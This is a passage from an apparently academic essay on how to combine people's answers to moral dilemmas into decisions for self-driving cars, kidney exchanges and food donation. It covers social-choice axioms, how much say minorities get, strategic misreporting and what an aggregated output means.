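The gap between the weighted sum and the network is only 1.2 percentage points, but part of it comes from dilemmas in which the weighted sum predicted the wrong majority. In some of these, the car would hit a person crossing illegally unless it swerved into an animal crossing legally. The model added the penalty for crossing illegally to the penalty for swerving, and together they outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. In one of these dilemmas, it predicted that 70 percent of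 people would let the person die, but only 30 percent did. Most people seem to apply something closer to a rule that humans come before animals, whatever the circumstances.

Agrawal and colleagues used the network's predictions to find missing features of this kind. Adding them, along with combinations of two or three features, raised the interpretable model's accuracy to 76.8 percent, the same as the network's. They then tested three of the patterns in new experiments. In one, participants chose to save a criminal over a dog 11 to 28 percent less often than they chose other people over a dog. In another, participants tended to be more lenient toward children who crossed illegally when no adult was with them. A plain weighted sum cannot represent this effect, because adding an adult to both sides leaves the score difference unchanged.

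People can also appear to disagree morally when the model leaves out a rule they share. Suppose two people always put humans before animals, but one happens to see more dilemmas with illegal crossings. Separate fits may give them different weights for obeying the law, even though they follow the same rule, and a mixture model might sort them into different camps. Before adding camps, an analyst should check whether extra features explain the differences.

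### One set of weights for a divided group

The common method, which fits a single set of weights to everybody's answers, has a more serious problem when people disagree. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) tested it against two requirements. Unanimity means that if everyone prefers one option to another, the model must score the preferred option higher. Majority consistency means that if some set of weights would rank every pair of options as the majority does, the model must produce that ranking. They proved that fitting a weighted sum can violate both, even when everyone compares every pair. The proof covers the logistic model and a wide class of similar methods.

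The proof uses two opposed camps, and its numbers can also describe voters at a food charity. Suppose the charity describes recipients by their size and by the poverty of the area they serve. Two thirds of the voters give each feature a weight of 1. The remaining third prefer small recipients, so they give size a weight of −1, and they give poverty a weight of 0.

| Recipient | Size | Poverty | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted score |
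|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.47 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The voters split two to one on every pair of recipients, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.69 on the logistic curve. The model cannot give all three pairs that difference, because A's lead over C has to equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. The best compromise is for A to lead B by 0.47 and B to lead C by 0.47. The only weights that produce these scores are 0.47 for size and 0 for poverty, even though two thirds of the voters care about poverty and nobody objects to counting it.

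Now suppose every recipient has a near-copy, and C's copy is 0.01 smaller and serves an area 0.02 poorer. Everyone prefers this copy to C, the minority because it is smaller and the majority because the extra poverty outweighs the lost size. The fitted model still scores the copy lower, because its scores depend only on size. The data now include a unanimous comparison between C and its copy, but the two are so similar that ranking them wrongly hardly worsens the fit.

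Weight averaging and voting both avoid this problem if the individual weights are accurate. When everyone's score difference is positive, the average is positive too, and every vote goes the same way. In the example, the average weights are 0.33 for size and 0.67 for poverty, which rank the copy above C. Fitting one set of weights to pooled answers causes the problem, because the answers show which recipient each person prefers but not by how much.

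*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares fitting the model to spending a limited budget. When camps disagree, large weights make the model badly wrong about one camp, so fitting keeps the weights small. These small weights are then set to match the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible formulas, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks. Under suitable assumptions, a weighted sum respects unanimity if the comparisons are chosen so that the differences between options cover all directions of the feature space evenly and have the same length. Even then, it can violate majority consistency. The Moral Machine's fixed contrasts do not cover the feature space evenly.

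Breaches of unanimity matter more in small groups, where voters are more likely to all agree. Among 1.3 million visitors to a website, hardly any comparison is unanimous, whereas a food charity with 23 voters may have many that are. Hollender and Kraiczy apply the unanimity requirement to a handful of written principles for a language model, treating each principle as a voter. If the requirement is breached, the model can rank a response above one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

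Fitting one model to everyone's answers can misjudge the majority even on a single question. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) note in *Differential Voting* that with one pair of options, the logistic fit follows the majority of answers. Most people may still prefer the other option. In the group with weights of −0.5 and +2, most people are opponents, but 58 percent of the answers would be yes under the logistic curve because the opponents answer less consistently than the supporters.

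With more options, the logistic fit behaves like Borda count, so it can reject an option that beats every rival by majority. An and colleagues found that it often did so in simulations that mixed groups with different preferences. They designed two other fitting methods, modelled on Copeland's and Kemeny's rules, which followed majorities much more closely. The simulations gave each option its own free score, so they do not show whether the new methods would respect unanimity when the scores must come from a weighted sum.

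Ge and colleagues offer a rule that satisfies both requirements with a weighted sum. The rule considers options in order of how many rivals they beat by majority. It places each option as high as possible, provided that some set of weights still produces the ranking and the ranking respects every unanimous preference. The guarantee assumes that each voter's own ranking comes from a weighted sum, which may not hold for the human-before-animal dilemmas.

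Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop that assumption in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. They let each option's score deviate from the weighted sum and find the smallest total deviation that meets the requirements. Nobody can calculate these deviations for options that voters have not compared, so they also developed a method that penalises the weighted sum for every comparison it gets wrong. On real data from a deliberation experiment, the resulting weights broke the two requirements 16 percent less often than those from the ordinary logistic fit.

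*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes estimating a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign of disagreement that a single score would not show. But separate ranges for two options do not show whether the same people favour both, which an analyst would need to know to identify a camp.

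## How much say a minority gets

When two camps disagree about a dilemma, one of them loses, however accurately an analyst has estimated everyone's weights. Over thousands of dilemmas, the camps could take turns losing, or the smaller one could lose every time. Feffer and colleagues studied how often the smaller camp gets its way when a population has two groups. They assumed that everyone in a group has the same weights. Real groups vary more, but this assumption makes exact calculations possible. The examples here use a minority of 30 percent.

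### The angle between two people's weights

A person's weights define an arrow with one coordinate for each feature. The option they favour depends only on the arrow's direction, so how often two people disagree depends only on the angle between their arrows.

The feature differences between two outcomes form an arrow too. A person prefers the first outcome if this arrow is less than 90° from their own. Two people disagree if it is less than 90° from one of them and more than 90° from the other. If the differences are equally likely to point in any direction, this happens with a probability of angle/π, where π radians is 180°. This gives

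share of pairs on which two people agree = (π − angle) / π

People whose weights are 90° apart agree on half of all pairs. At 150°, they agree on only one in six.

The average of two groups' arrows lies between them, so in every dispute it favours the same option as one of the groups. Feffer and colleagues show that

minority's share of disputes = angle between majority and average / angle between majority and minority

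Suppose the majority's weights are (1, 0) and the minority's are (0, 1), which puts them 90° apart. The average is (0.7, 0.3), which is 23° from the majority, so the minority wins 23/90, or 26 percent, of the disputes. If the groups are 150° apart, the minority's weights are (−0.87, 0.5) and the average is (0.44, 0.15), which is 19° from the majority, so the minority wins 13 percent. If the groups are exactly opposed, the minority's weights shorten the average without changing its direction, so the minority wins no disputes.

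| How the group decides | Minority's share of disputes at 90° | Minority's share of disputes at 150° |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging, or the group mean | 26% | 13% |
| Hard vote on each dilemma | 0% | 0% |
| A randomly chosen person's weights | 30% | 30% |

The group mean of a hierarchical model gives the same result as averaging people's weights if everyone has answered the same number of dilemmas. Modeling disagreement carefully therefore does not help the minority if the decision uses only the mean.

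A soft vote falls between the first two rows, closer to weight averaging when score differences are small and closer to a hard vote when they are large.

The methods also differ in which disputes the minority wins. With weight averaging, the minority wins when its score difference is more than 7/3 times the majority's, which tends to happen when the majority is nearly indifferent. If a randomly chosen person's weights decide each dispute, the minority wins 30 percent of them, even among those that matter most to the majority.

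These results depend on Feffer and colleagues' assumption that both groups' arrows are the same length. If the minority's arrow were twice as long, weight averaging would give it 45 percent of the disputes when the arrows are 90° apart, well above its share of the population. The 2017 voting system does not equalise the lengths, so its averages could favour a minority that answers more consistently than the majority.

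One argument for the hard vote is that it satisfies the most people in each dispute. Someone picked at random from this population would win 70 percent of disputes under a hard vote, 60 percent under weight averaging at 90°, and 58 percent if a random person's weights decided. Giving the minority more say means that more people lose each dispute on average, but the argument for it is that otherwise the same people lose every dispute.

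### A proportional set of weights

Baharav and colleagues looked for a single set of weights that would treat every group in proportion to its size. Weight averaging chooses the arrow with the smallest total squared distance from everyone's arrows. Their alternative, the angular mean, chooses the arrow w with the smallest total squared angle:

minimise Σ_i α_i × angle(w, w_i)²

Here w_i is the set of weights of group i, and α_i is the group's share of the population. With two groups and a 30 percent minority, the angular mean lies 30 percent of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's. The mean is 27° from the majority's arrow when the two arrows are 90° apart, and 45° from it when they are 150° apart. The minority wins 30 percent of the disputes in both cases.

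With more groups, Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean is never more than (1 − α_i) × 180° from group i. If the angular mean were further away, moving it around the same circle to the other side of that group's arrow would lower the total, so it could not have been the minimum. The agreement formula then implies that each group i agrees with the angular mean on at least a share α_i of all pairs.

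This guarantee is weaker than guaranteeing the minority a share of the disputed pairs, because it also counts pairs on which everyone agrees. Weight averaging easily meets it at 90°, where the minority agrees with the result on 63 percent of all pairs, but fails at 150°, where the minority agrees on 27 percent.

The guarantee also applies to a group only if its members have identical weights. If 300,000 people in a population of a million have similar but slightly different weights, the theorem guarantees each of them agreement on just one pair in a million. In practice, they would probably get agreement on many more pairs.

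The proof requires the options to come from a spherically symmetric distribution, in which every direction in the feature space is equally likely. If every dilemma instead differed only in age, any fixed set of weights would either always favour the young or always favour the old, so one side would lose every time. The Moral Machine's fixed contrasts are closer to this case than to the symmetric one. Baharav and colleagues also tried distributions that favoured some directions, and the angular mean still gave every voter in their real data sets at least a proportional share.

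### Five rules on three data sets

The researchers compared the angular mean with four other rules, including weight averaging, Borda count and the geometric median. The geometric median chooses the arrow with the smallest total distance from everyone's. It is less sensitive to outliers because it doesn't square the distances.

The last rule was proportional sequential Borda, which Patrick Lederer introduced in 2025. It builds a ranking from the top, giving each place to the Borda winner among the remaining options. After filling each place, it reduces each voter's influence according to how much that voter contributed to the winner's score, so voters who ranked the winner low have more influence on the next place.

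The voters' weights came from the Moral Machine, kidney-allocation and 412 Food Rescue data, but the options were artificial. The researchers drew 2,000 batches of ten random options and used each rule to rank the options in each batch. They divided each voter's agreement with the ranking by that voter's share of the population. The reported score is the lowest result, so a score of 1 means the worst-off voter got exactly a proportional share.

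On the original data, the rules performed almost identically. Under each one, the worst-off voter agreed with the result on about 81 percent of pairs in the Moral Machine data, just under 60 percent in the food data and a third in the kidney data. The average angle between two voters was 21° in the Moral Machine data, 57° in the kidney data and 62° in the food data.

The Moral Machine's low figure is weak evidence of how similar people are, because its 137 "voters" are again countries, each with one set of weights fitted to its pooled answers. Suppose two camps have weights 90° apart and split 70–30 in one country and 50–50 in another. If pooling works roughly like averaging people's weights, the two countries' weights would be only 22° apart, about the same as the average in the data.

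The voters in the kidney and food data sets are individuals, so those data sets are better evidence that the choice of rule often matters little. But errors in the separate fits probably still make people look somewhat more different than they are.

To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only two features from each data set, choosing the pair on which the angles between voters varied most. The rules then gave very different results:

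| Rule | Moral Machine | Kidney allocation | Food donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Geometric median | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Angular mean | 1.9 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Borda count | 4.5 | 11 | 1.7 |
| Sequential Borda | 30 | 76 | 5.7 |

The angular mean scores above 1 in all three columns, but with 137 voters a proportional share is only about 0.7 percent of pairs. A score of 1.9 therefore means that the worst-off country agrees with the result on about 1.4 percent of pairs, compared with about 22 percent under sequential Borda.

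For the Moral Machine, the two features were large women and male executives, chosen from 276 possible pairs. The test shows how the rules behave when voters are divided. It is not evidence that countries are divided about the dilemmas people actually judged.

The angular mean also doesn't always do better than weight averaging. The researchers repeated the test with random population shares for the voters, drawn once for each data set. On the two-feature Moral Machine data, weight averaging scored 2.4 and the angular mean 1.5, although the paper describes the order of the rules as unchanged. When the researchers instead selected small samples of sharply divided voters, the angular mean and sequential Borda did clearly better than the other three rules.

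Sequential Borda's high scores would not carry over to the Moral Machine's own dilemmas. The rule compensates voters who lose out at the top of a ranking by giving them more say further down, but a dilemma with two options has only one place to decide. The first Borda winner takes it, so the rule becomes a majority vote and a 30 percent minority loses every dispute. To compensate people across accidents, a system would have to keep a record of who lost the earlier ones. Researchers have studied such rules, but under them a car could treat two identical accidents differently.

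A fixed set of weights is consistent across accidents, but Baharav and colleagues prove that no such set can give every group its share within each batch. The shortfall shrinks as the batches get larger.

### When people answer strategically

All of this assumes that people answer honestly. Feffer and colleagues also treated weight averaging as a game in which each group can report any weight vector of length one. They found that the majority can always make the average match its own true weights exactly, whatever the minority reports.

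In the 90° example, the majority can report (0.90, −0.43) instead of its true weights, (1, 0), pretending to oppose the feature that the minority values. The average becomes (0.63, 0), which has the same direction as the majority's true weights, and the minority's share of disputes falls from 26 percent to zero.

The minority can exaggerate too, but it can turn the average by at most arcsin(α/(1 − α)) away from the majority's reported weights, where α is the minority's share of the population. For a 30 percent minority, this is about 25°. The majority can offset that pull by reporting weights about 25° from its true ones in the opposite direction.

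An equilibrium is a pair of reports that neither group can improve by changing only its own. With a 30 percent minority, one exists if the groups are less than about 155° apart, and the majority wins every dispute in it. If they are further apart, at least one group can always gain by changing its report. This limit falls as the minority grows, to about 125° at 45 percent.

This is a weakness of weight averaging, but it would be hard to exploit on the Moral Machine. In their game, Feffer and colleagues assume that people know the group sizes and the direction of the average. They argue informally that group members would not need to coordinate, but one visitor among 1.3 million can barely move the average and has little reason to try. A food charity with 23 voters who know one another is more vulnerable.

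The angular mean has the same weakness. If the minority in the 90° example is honest, the majority can make the angular mean match its own true weights by reporting weights 39° further from the minority's. The proportional guarantee then applies to the weights people report, not to what they want.

When there are two options, a hard vote among separately fitted models gives people no incentive to lie. Each person's answers affect only their own ballot, and if the model can represent their views, lying can only make that ballot worse.

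Another remedy is the coordinate-wise median, which uses the middle value of each weight across people. Feffer and colleagues note that no individual can gain by misreporting under this rule, though a coordinated group still can. When 70 percent of people have the same weights, the median always equals those weights, so the majority wins every dispute even if everyone is honest. The geometric median gives the same result here, and individuals can sometimes gain by misreporting under it.

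Choosing a random person's weights, which economists call random dictatorship, is both proportional and safe from strategic answers. Ana's answers matter only if the draw picks her, and then honest answers serve her best. According to Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2021), in *Strategyproof Learning*, Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that it is the only voting rule that never rewards lying, always follows unanimous preferences and treats all the options alike. (The result concerns votes with more than two options, since majority voting has the same properties with two.)

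Gibbard himself called such lotteries "unattractive" because they leave so much to chance. Feffer and colleagues object that one person's preferences may be a poor basis for major social decisions. How often the draw takes place also matters. A 30 percent minority wins about 30 percent of disputes over time if there is a new draw for every accident, but a single draw for a whole fleet gives it a 30 percent chance of winning them all.

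Similar problems arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's comparisons of its responses. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) give each person their own weights and allow them to answer as if they had different ones. In their worst case, a single person who disagrees with everyone else makes the result almost useless by exaggerating how much they care about a feature that nobody cares about.

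With k people, any method that never rewards lying can guarantee only 1/k of the best possible total benefit. The proof uses the fact that such a method must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options.

The proposed compromise is to fit each person's weights separately, take the median and allow for uncertainty in the fits. The possible gain from lying shrinks as people answer more questions. However, this guarantee assumes that the system can adjust every feature independently, which a car choosing between two outcomes cannot do. The bound on the lost benefit also includes the number of people multiplied by the square root of the number of features divided by the number of answers per person. With 23 features, 14 answers each and more than a million people, the bound is too large to guarantee anything.

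### How one person's answers change other people's votes

Hierarchical estimation removes the protection that a vote among separate fits offers, because anyone who moves the group mean also moves other people's estimates.

Suppose Dora belongs to a group of ten whose weights on sparing the young have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1. Her few answers suggested a weight of −2. The estimates for Dora and eight other members each have a sampling variance of 4. The tenth member, Greta, has answered many more dilemmas, so her estimate has a sampling variance of 0.25. The best estimate of the group mean counts each person in proportion to 1/(sampling variance + group variance), which is 0.2 for each of the nine and 0.8 for Greta. Greta has 31 percent of the influence on the group mean, although she is a tenth of the group.

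If Greta answers as though her weight on sparing the young were 3 points higher than it is, the group mean rises by 0.92. Dora's estimate moves by 80 percent of that, from 0.0 to 0.74. Her model will now vote for sparing the young, although her own answers favoured the old. (This holds the group variance fixed. An outlier like Greta would also raise the estimated variance, which would weaken the pull on Dora.)

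In a group of 10,000, Greta's influence on the mean would be about 0.04 percent. But the majority as a whole still shifts the minority's estimates, even if everyone is honest. For the two groups that are 150° apart, suppose shrinkage moves everyone's estimate 80 percent of the way to the group mean. Ignoring random errors, using a randomly chosen person's estimated weights then gives the minority 16 percent of the disputes instead of 30 percent, and so does using the angular mean of the estimates. Both methods are still proportional to the estimated weights, but shrinkage has already moved the minority's estimates towards the majority's.

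Picking a person at random and then drawing weights from that person's full posterior would restore the 30 percent, as long as the group distribution contains the right two camps.

The normal group distribution also makes the group mean sensitive to people with extreme weights. The logarithm of its density falls with the square of the distance from the mean, so people further from the mean pull harder on it. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) showed that, in a closely related kind of model, a penalty on squared distance lets one person move the shared model without limit, given enough answers, while a penalty on unsquared distance caps each person's pull.

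*Strategyproof Learning* uses such a cap. Each person has a separate model, and a penalty keeps it close to a shared one, much as a group distribution does. Each person can pull each of the shared weights with at most a fixed force, and people who have given few answers pull less. Once someone has answered enough questions, other people's answers can hardly change their personal model. In a test on tweets from 100 people, this method predicted the next word about as well as a squared penalty did, so the cap need not reduce accuracy much.

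Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that answering honestly is the best strategy under this method if a person's answers provide information about each weight separately. They also prove that without this condition, there is no general limit on how much someone can gain by lying. Moral Machine answers do not meet the condition because many dilemmas involve several features at once.

The cap also applies to people with sincere but unusual convictions. When everyone has given many answers, the shared model approaches the coordinate-wise median. A 30 percent minority facing a united majority would then win no disputes, whereas it would win 13 to 26 percent of them under the group mean that the cap was meant to protect.

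## What the combined output means

If a car hits someone because of a calculation that combined other people's answers to dilemmas, the victim's family can ask whose judgement it was. The literature variously describes the combined output as the group's norm, the result of a vote, or an estimate that may be closer to the moral truth than any one person's opinion. Each interpretation would give the output a different kind of authority, and dilemma choices only partly support the premises behind each one.

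### The group mean as the group's norm

Kim and colleagues call the group mean the "group norm", and they describe learning a group's shared values as an important step towards machines that make socially optimal choices. The mean summarises what the group's members tend to choose, whereas a norm usually means a standard that members accept and expect one another to follow. The Moral Machine's scenarios don't measure these expectations. Researchers could ask about them directly, for example by having visitors guess what most people in their country would choose and say whether they would blame someone who chose differently.

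Perhaps nobody holds the average weights. In the earlier population with camps at −0.5 and +2, the mean of 0.5 falls between them, where there is nobody. Even when the distribution has a single peak, few people are close to the mean on every weight if there are many features. If 18 weights vary independently and normally, only about one person in a thousand is within one standard deviation of the mean on all of them.

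A norm need not match any member's private opinion, since people often accept a compromise that none of them would have chosen alone. But the compromise is a norm only because they accept it, and an average contains no information about whether they do.

Averaging can also produce an order that the separate answers lack. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested four language models on conflicts between moral principles, varying the severity of the violations and the order of presentation. Averaged over 12 conditions, all four models seemed to share a consistent ranking, with the same principle first and the same one last, but the study concludes that this ranking was an artefact of averaging. An average over many different dilemmas could also hide this kind of inconsistency in people.

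### Putting people's weights on one scale

Even as a summary, the group mean depends on the size of each person's weights, which reflects both how much they care and how consistently they answer. Suppose Hugo cares as much about saving the young as Ines does about saving the old. In dilemmas where only age differs, Hugo saves the young 95 percent of the time, but Ines saves the old only 73 percent of the time because she often taps the wrong picture on her phone. The logit model gives them weights of about 2.9 and −1.0, so their average clearly favours the young.

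Consistency is not a clear sign of careful thought. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. People who considered more features changed their answers more often, and people who took longer to decide also did, to a lesser extent. Weight averaging may therefore give extra influence to people who follow one simple rule.

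The obvious remedy is to put everyone's weights on the same scale before averaging, but the choice of scale can change the decision. The scale makes no difference to one person's rankings, so anyone studying a single person can pick whichever is convenient. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (2026), which deals with heart transplants, uses two scales. On one, a person's weights add up to one. On the other, which Baharav and colleagues also use, the vector of weights has length one.

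Economists have a more principled method, relative utilitarianism, which scores each person's worst option 0 and their best 1, and adds up the scores. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) starts from John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If a society's preferences are rational and respect unanimous agreement, they must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, so Peitler and Schlag add conditions that do, and arrive at two versions of relative utilitarianism. One version takes each person's worst and best from the options currently available, and the other takes them from all the options that could ever arise.

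For a car with two options, the first version is simply a hard vote, because each person gives 1 to the outcome they prefer and 0 to the other. The second version keeps some of the strength of people's preferences, so it resembles weight averaging on a common scale. Here is the original dilemma with Ana, Ben and Carla again, with positive numbers in favour of swerving:

| Scale for each person | Ana | Ben | Carla | Total | The car |
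|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights as fitted | 2.5 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | swerves |
| List of weights has length one | 0.82 | −0.56 | −0.45 | −0.18 | stays on course |
| Best and worst among outcomes that save up to one child and one red-light crosser | 0.71 | −0.43 | −0.33 | −0.05 | stays on course |
| Best and worst among outcomes that save up to one child and five red-light crossers | 0.45 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.25 | swerves |
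| Best and worst of the two outcomes on the road | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | stays on course |

The third and fourth rows differ only in which imaginary outcomes the analyst counts as possible. Ben and Carla care most about red-light crossers, so allowing for five such crossers widens the range of their scales and makes this dilemma look minor to them. As a result, the car now swerves, even though the people and the accident are the same.

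Peitler and Schlag use an example with five children to defend looking beyond the available options. Under one option, four of them get 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, but the fifth dies of an illness that the other option would cure. A vote goes four to one for the extra toys. Almost anyone would overrule it, because the fifth child has so much more at stake.

The story is convincing because the fifth child's preference is about her own life. Ana is judging what should happen to strangers, and if the decision goes against her, she is no worse off than Ben would be if it went against him. Her strong conviction might deserve extra weight if it came from knowledge or long reflection, but the size of her fitted weights isn't evidence of either.

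These theories also measure strength of preference differently, using choices between gambles. Someone who is indifferent between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C places B halfway between A and C. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) argues that normalised utilities of this kind, and their logarithms, are among the only ones that can be compared across people. This is a serious answer to the old complaint that any scale is arbitrary, though it still leaves more than one valid way to add up people's utilities. The Moral Machine offers no gambles, so the argument does not justify comparing weights whose size depends partly on how consistently each person chose.

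### A kidney exchange with one set of scores

Researchers ran into the same problem with kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible swap donors. An algorithm looks for the swaps that allow the most transplants and often finds several equally good solutions. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, wanted to use people's moral judgements to break these ties.

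In a first survey, 100 people said which characteristics of patients a policy ought to consider. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight imaginary patients in pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Each person judged all 28 pairs, which gave 8,092 comparisons.

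The team fitted a single score p to each type of patient, using everybody's answers:

P(choose patient i over patient j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank received a score of 1. The same patient with skin cancer in remission received 0.236, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission received 0.003.

Noothigattu and colleagues point out that these scores do not measure the value of saving each patient. If people choose a young patient over an old one with probability 0.9, the young patient's score is nine times as high, but society does not necessarily value that patient nine times as much. Suppose everyone thought the young patient deserved very slight priority and always chose accordingly. The probability would be 1 and the ratio of the scores infinite, although nobody saw much difference between the two patients.

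Freedman and colleagues likewise write that the gap between their top two scores does not mean that saving the first patient is over four times as important as saving the second. They therefore use the scores only to choose among solutions with the maximum number of transplants. Without this restriction, one patient of the top type would outweigh four of the second type (4 × 0.236 = 0.94), even though no respondent had compared one patient with several.

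The sizes of the scores can still change how a tie is broken. Transplants for one patient of the top type and one of the bottom type score 1.003 together, compared with 0.47 for two patients of the second type. The team also tried nearly equal scores in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the second pair then scores higher, by 1.998 to 1.993. In simulations of five years of matching, however, the two sets of scores gave very similar results. Both favoured the top types heavily, and with the original scores the top type received a match nearly twice as often as the bottom type. The exact scale therefore hardly matters for breaking ties in a kidney exchange, but it does matter for a car that has to weigh one child against three adults.

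The single set of scores always ranks the healthy young patient who rarely drinks above the healthy young heavy drinker, although some respondents chose the drinker. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, refitted the same answers with a normal distribution of weights across people, much as Kim's team did for the Moral Machine. Whenever a patient and donor joined the simulated exchange, the algorithm drew new weights from this distribution, scaled the resulting scores to run from 0 to 1, and used them to rank the patients who could receive that donor's kidney.

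The chosen patients ranked higher under the sampled weights than under the single set of scores, as expected, because the algorithm used the sampled weights to choose them. More importantly, the algorithm uses the group's full range of opinion without having to assume that the average is the norm for everyone. However, two identical patients can receive different priority because the weights are sampled at random.

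### The result as a vote

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) suggested letting models of people's moral values vote, and Noothigattu's team built its system on that idea. Voting doesn't require a shared norm or a common scale for strength of feeling, but it does require the right voters and ballots that accurately represent their values.

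The Moral Machine's voters were self-selected visitors to a website built to study how people judge dilemmas. Someone who answered 13 scenarios out of curiosity has not obviously authorised a car to act on the answers. Participants in the food-donation project were better placed to authorise the use of their models, since they knew what the models were for and could replace them with rules of their own.

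How well a ballot represents its voter depends partly on whether the voter would give the same answers again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and repeated six of the comparisons in every session. In the larger of their two studies, 52 participants almost never changed their answers to the three easy comparisons. On the three controversial ones, they departed from their usual answer 12 to 14 percent of the time. Only five participants never changed an answer.

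Carelessness does not seem to explain the unusual answers, because they took longer than the usual ones. People also wavered more when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores. The logit model predicts this and a soft vote allows for it, so wavering on close calls is not in itself an objection to either method.

A change in the weights themselves would be more serious. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session. Models of the same person made the same prediction on about 80 percent of comparisons, compared with about 74 percent for models of different people. At first sight, a model fitted to someone's choices last week represents them only slightly better than a stranger's model would.

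The real difference is probably larger, because the models of the same person used one session each and so contained more error than the models of different people, which used all of each person's sessions. The researchers also simulated participants who followed a fixed rule perfectly, and even their models agreed across sessions only about 88 percent of the time. Fitting error could therefore explain more than half of the disagreement between models of the same person.

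This matters more when there are fewer voters. In one of the controversial comparisons, 52.9 percent of the answers favoured the first patient. With a few dozen voters, ordinary changes of mind could reverse that result within a week. If a million people voted and changed their minds independently, the changes would nearly cancel out in the total, though each ballot would be no more reliable.

Keswani and colleagues found similar instability in 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison, and agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew. Many participants came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. This may be because they were tired, which would be a reason for a designer to prefer their earlier answers,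 or because they had worked out what they really thought, which would make the later answers better. The researchers conclude that it is impossible to tell from choices alone which explanation is right for a given person.

A ballot can also misrepresent someone whose answers never change. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, some participants considered only whether a patient had any dependents, and ignored how many. Such a person would see no difference between two otherwise identical patients with one and three dependents, but a weighted sum would give their vote to the patient with three. Others just counted how many features favoured each patient.

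*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents models that can represent such habits. The models first simplify each feature with a learned rule, such as "any dependents or none", then combine the results. They predicted people's kidney-allocation decisions at least as well as earlier models.

Asking more questions does not fix a formula that doesn't match how people decide. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who decide by a short series of yes-or-no tests and fitted weighted sums to their answers. The error stayed relatively high even when an algorithm picked the questions expected to be most informative.

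### Ballots filled in from other people's answers

Hierarchical estimation also raises doubt about whose vote is being counted. When Dora has answered only a few dilemmas, her estimated weight is 20 percent her own estimate and 80 percent the group mean. A critic would say that this is no longer her vote, because the majority influences the result once through its own ballots and again through hers. The critic could add that people would reject an election in which officials completed half-empty ballots to match the local result.

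A defender of pooling would answer that the completed ballot predicts Dora's choices better, or at least that such ballots do so on average. Kim's team found such an improvement with only eight answers per person. The defender can add that separate fits also fill in gaps, as when a penalty on large weights gave Flora a weight of zero for doctors. If something has to fill the gap, the opinions of people in her group seem a better guess than zero.

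The critic can accept all of this and still object that predicting someone's choice well does not give anyone the authority to make it for them. Suppose Dora's age and country predicted her choices better than her own few answers did. By the defender's reasoning, the designer should then ignore her answers and fill in her ballot from her age and country, but hardly anyone would call the result her vote. The completed ballot may also represent people with unusual convictions less well, and they have the most reason to want a vote of their own.

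The defender can also reply that people let others' opinions influence them anyway. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) varied what participants learned about how divided others were over everyday moral conflicts and how certain each side was, and found that both affected their judgements. Perhaps shrinkage only changes Dora's estimated weights as she would change them herself if she knew what her group thought. But Dora would then decide for herself how far to move, and the model doesn't account for how open she is to persuasion.

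Much of this dispute depends on the purpose of the vote. If the aim is to estimate the result of a full group vote, completed ballots are reasonable evidence, much like a pollster's adjustments, and the soft vote based on the full posterior is a good way to count them. If the aim is to give each person a say, the designer should ask Dora more questions, or show her the completed ballot and let her correct it.

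With enough answers, the problem largely disappears. Each of the 404 participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues had made at least 180 choices, and models fitted to one person's choices predicted that person better than a language model trained on everyone's. (The individual models were also of a different type, so pooling may not be the only reason for the gap.)

### Pooling as a way to cancel moral error

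Conitzer and colleagues also gave a more ambitious reason for combining people's views. They suggested, in a passage that Noothigattu's team quotes, that the result may be morally better than any individual's judgement because individual mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate".

Pooling magnifies whatever tendency people share, whether good or bad. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics for majority votes in 1785. If 1,001 people choose between two options, and each independently has a 55 percent chance of picking the right one, the majority is right 99.9 percent of the time. If each person's chance is 45 percent, the majority is right only 0.1 percent of the time.

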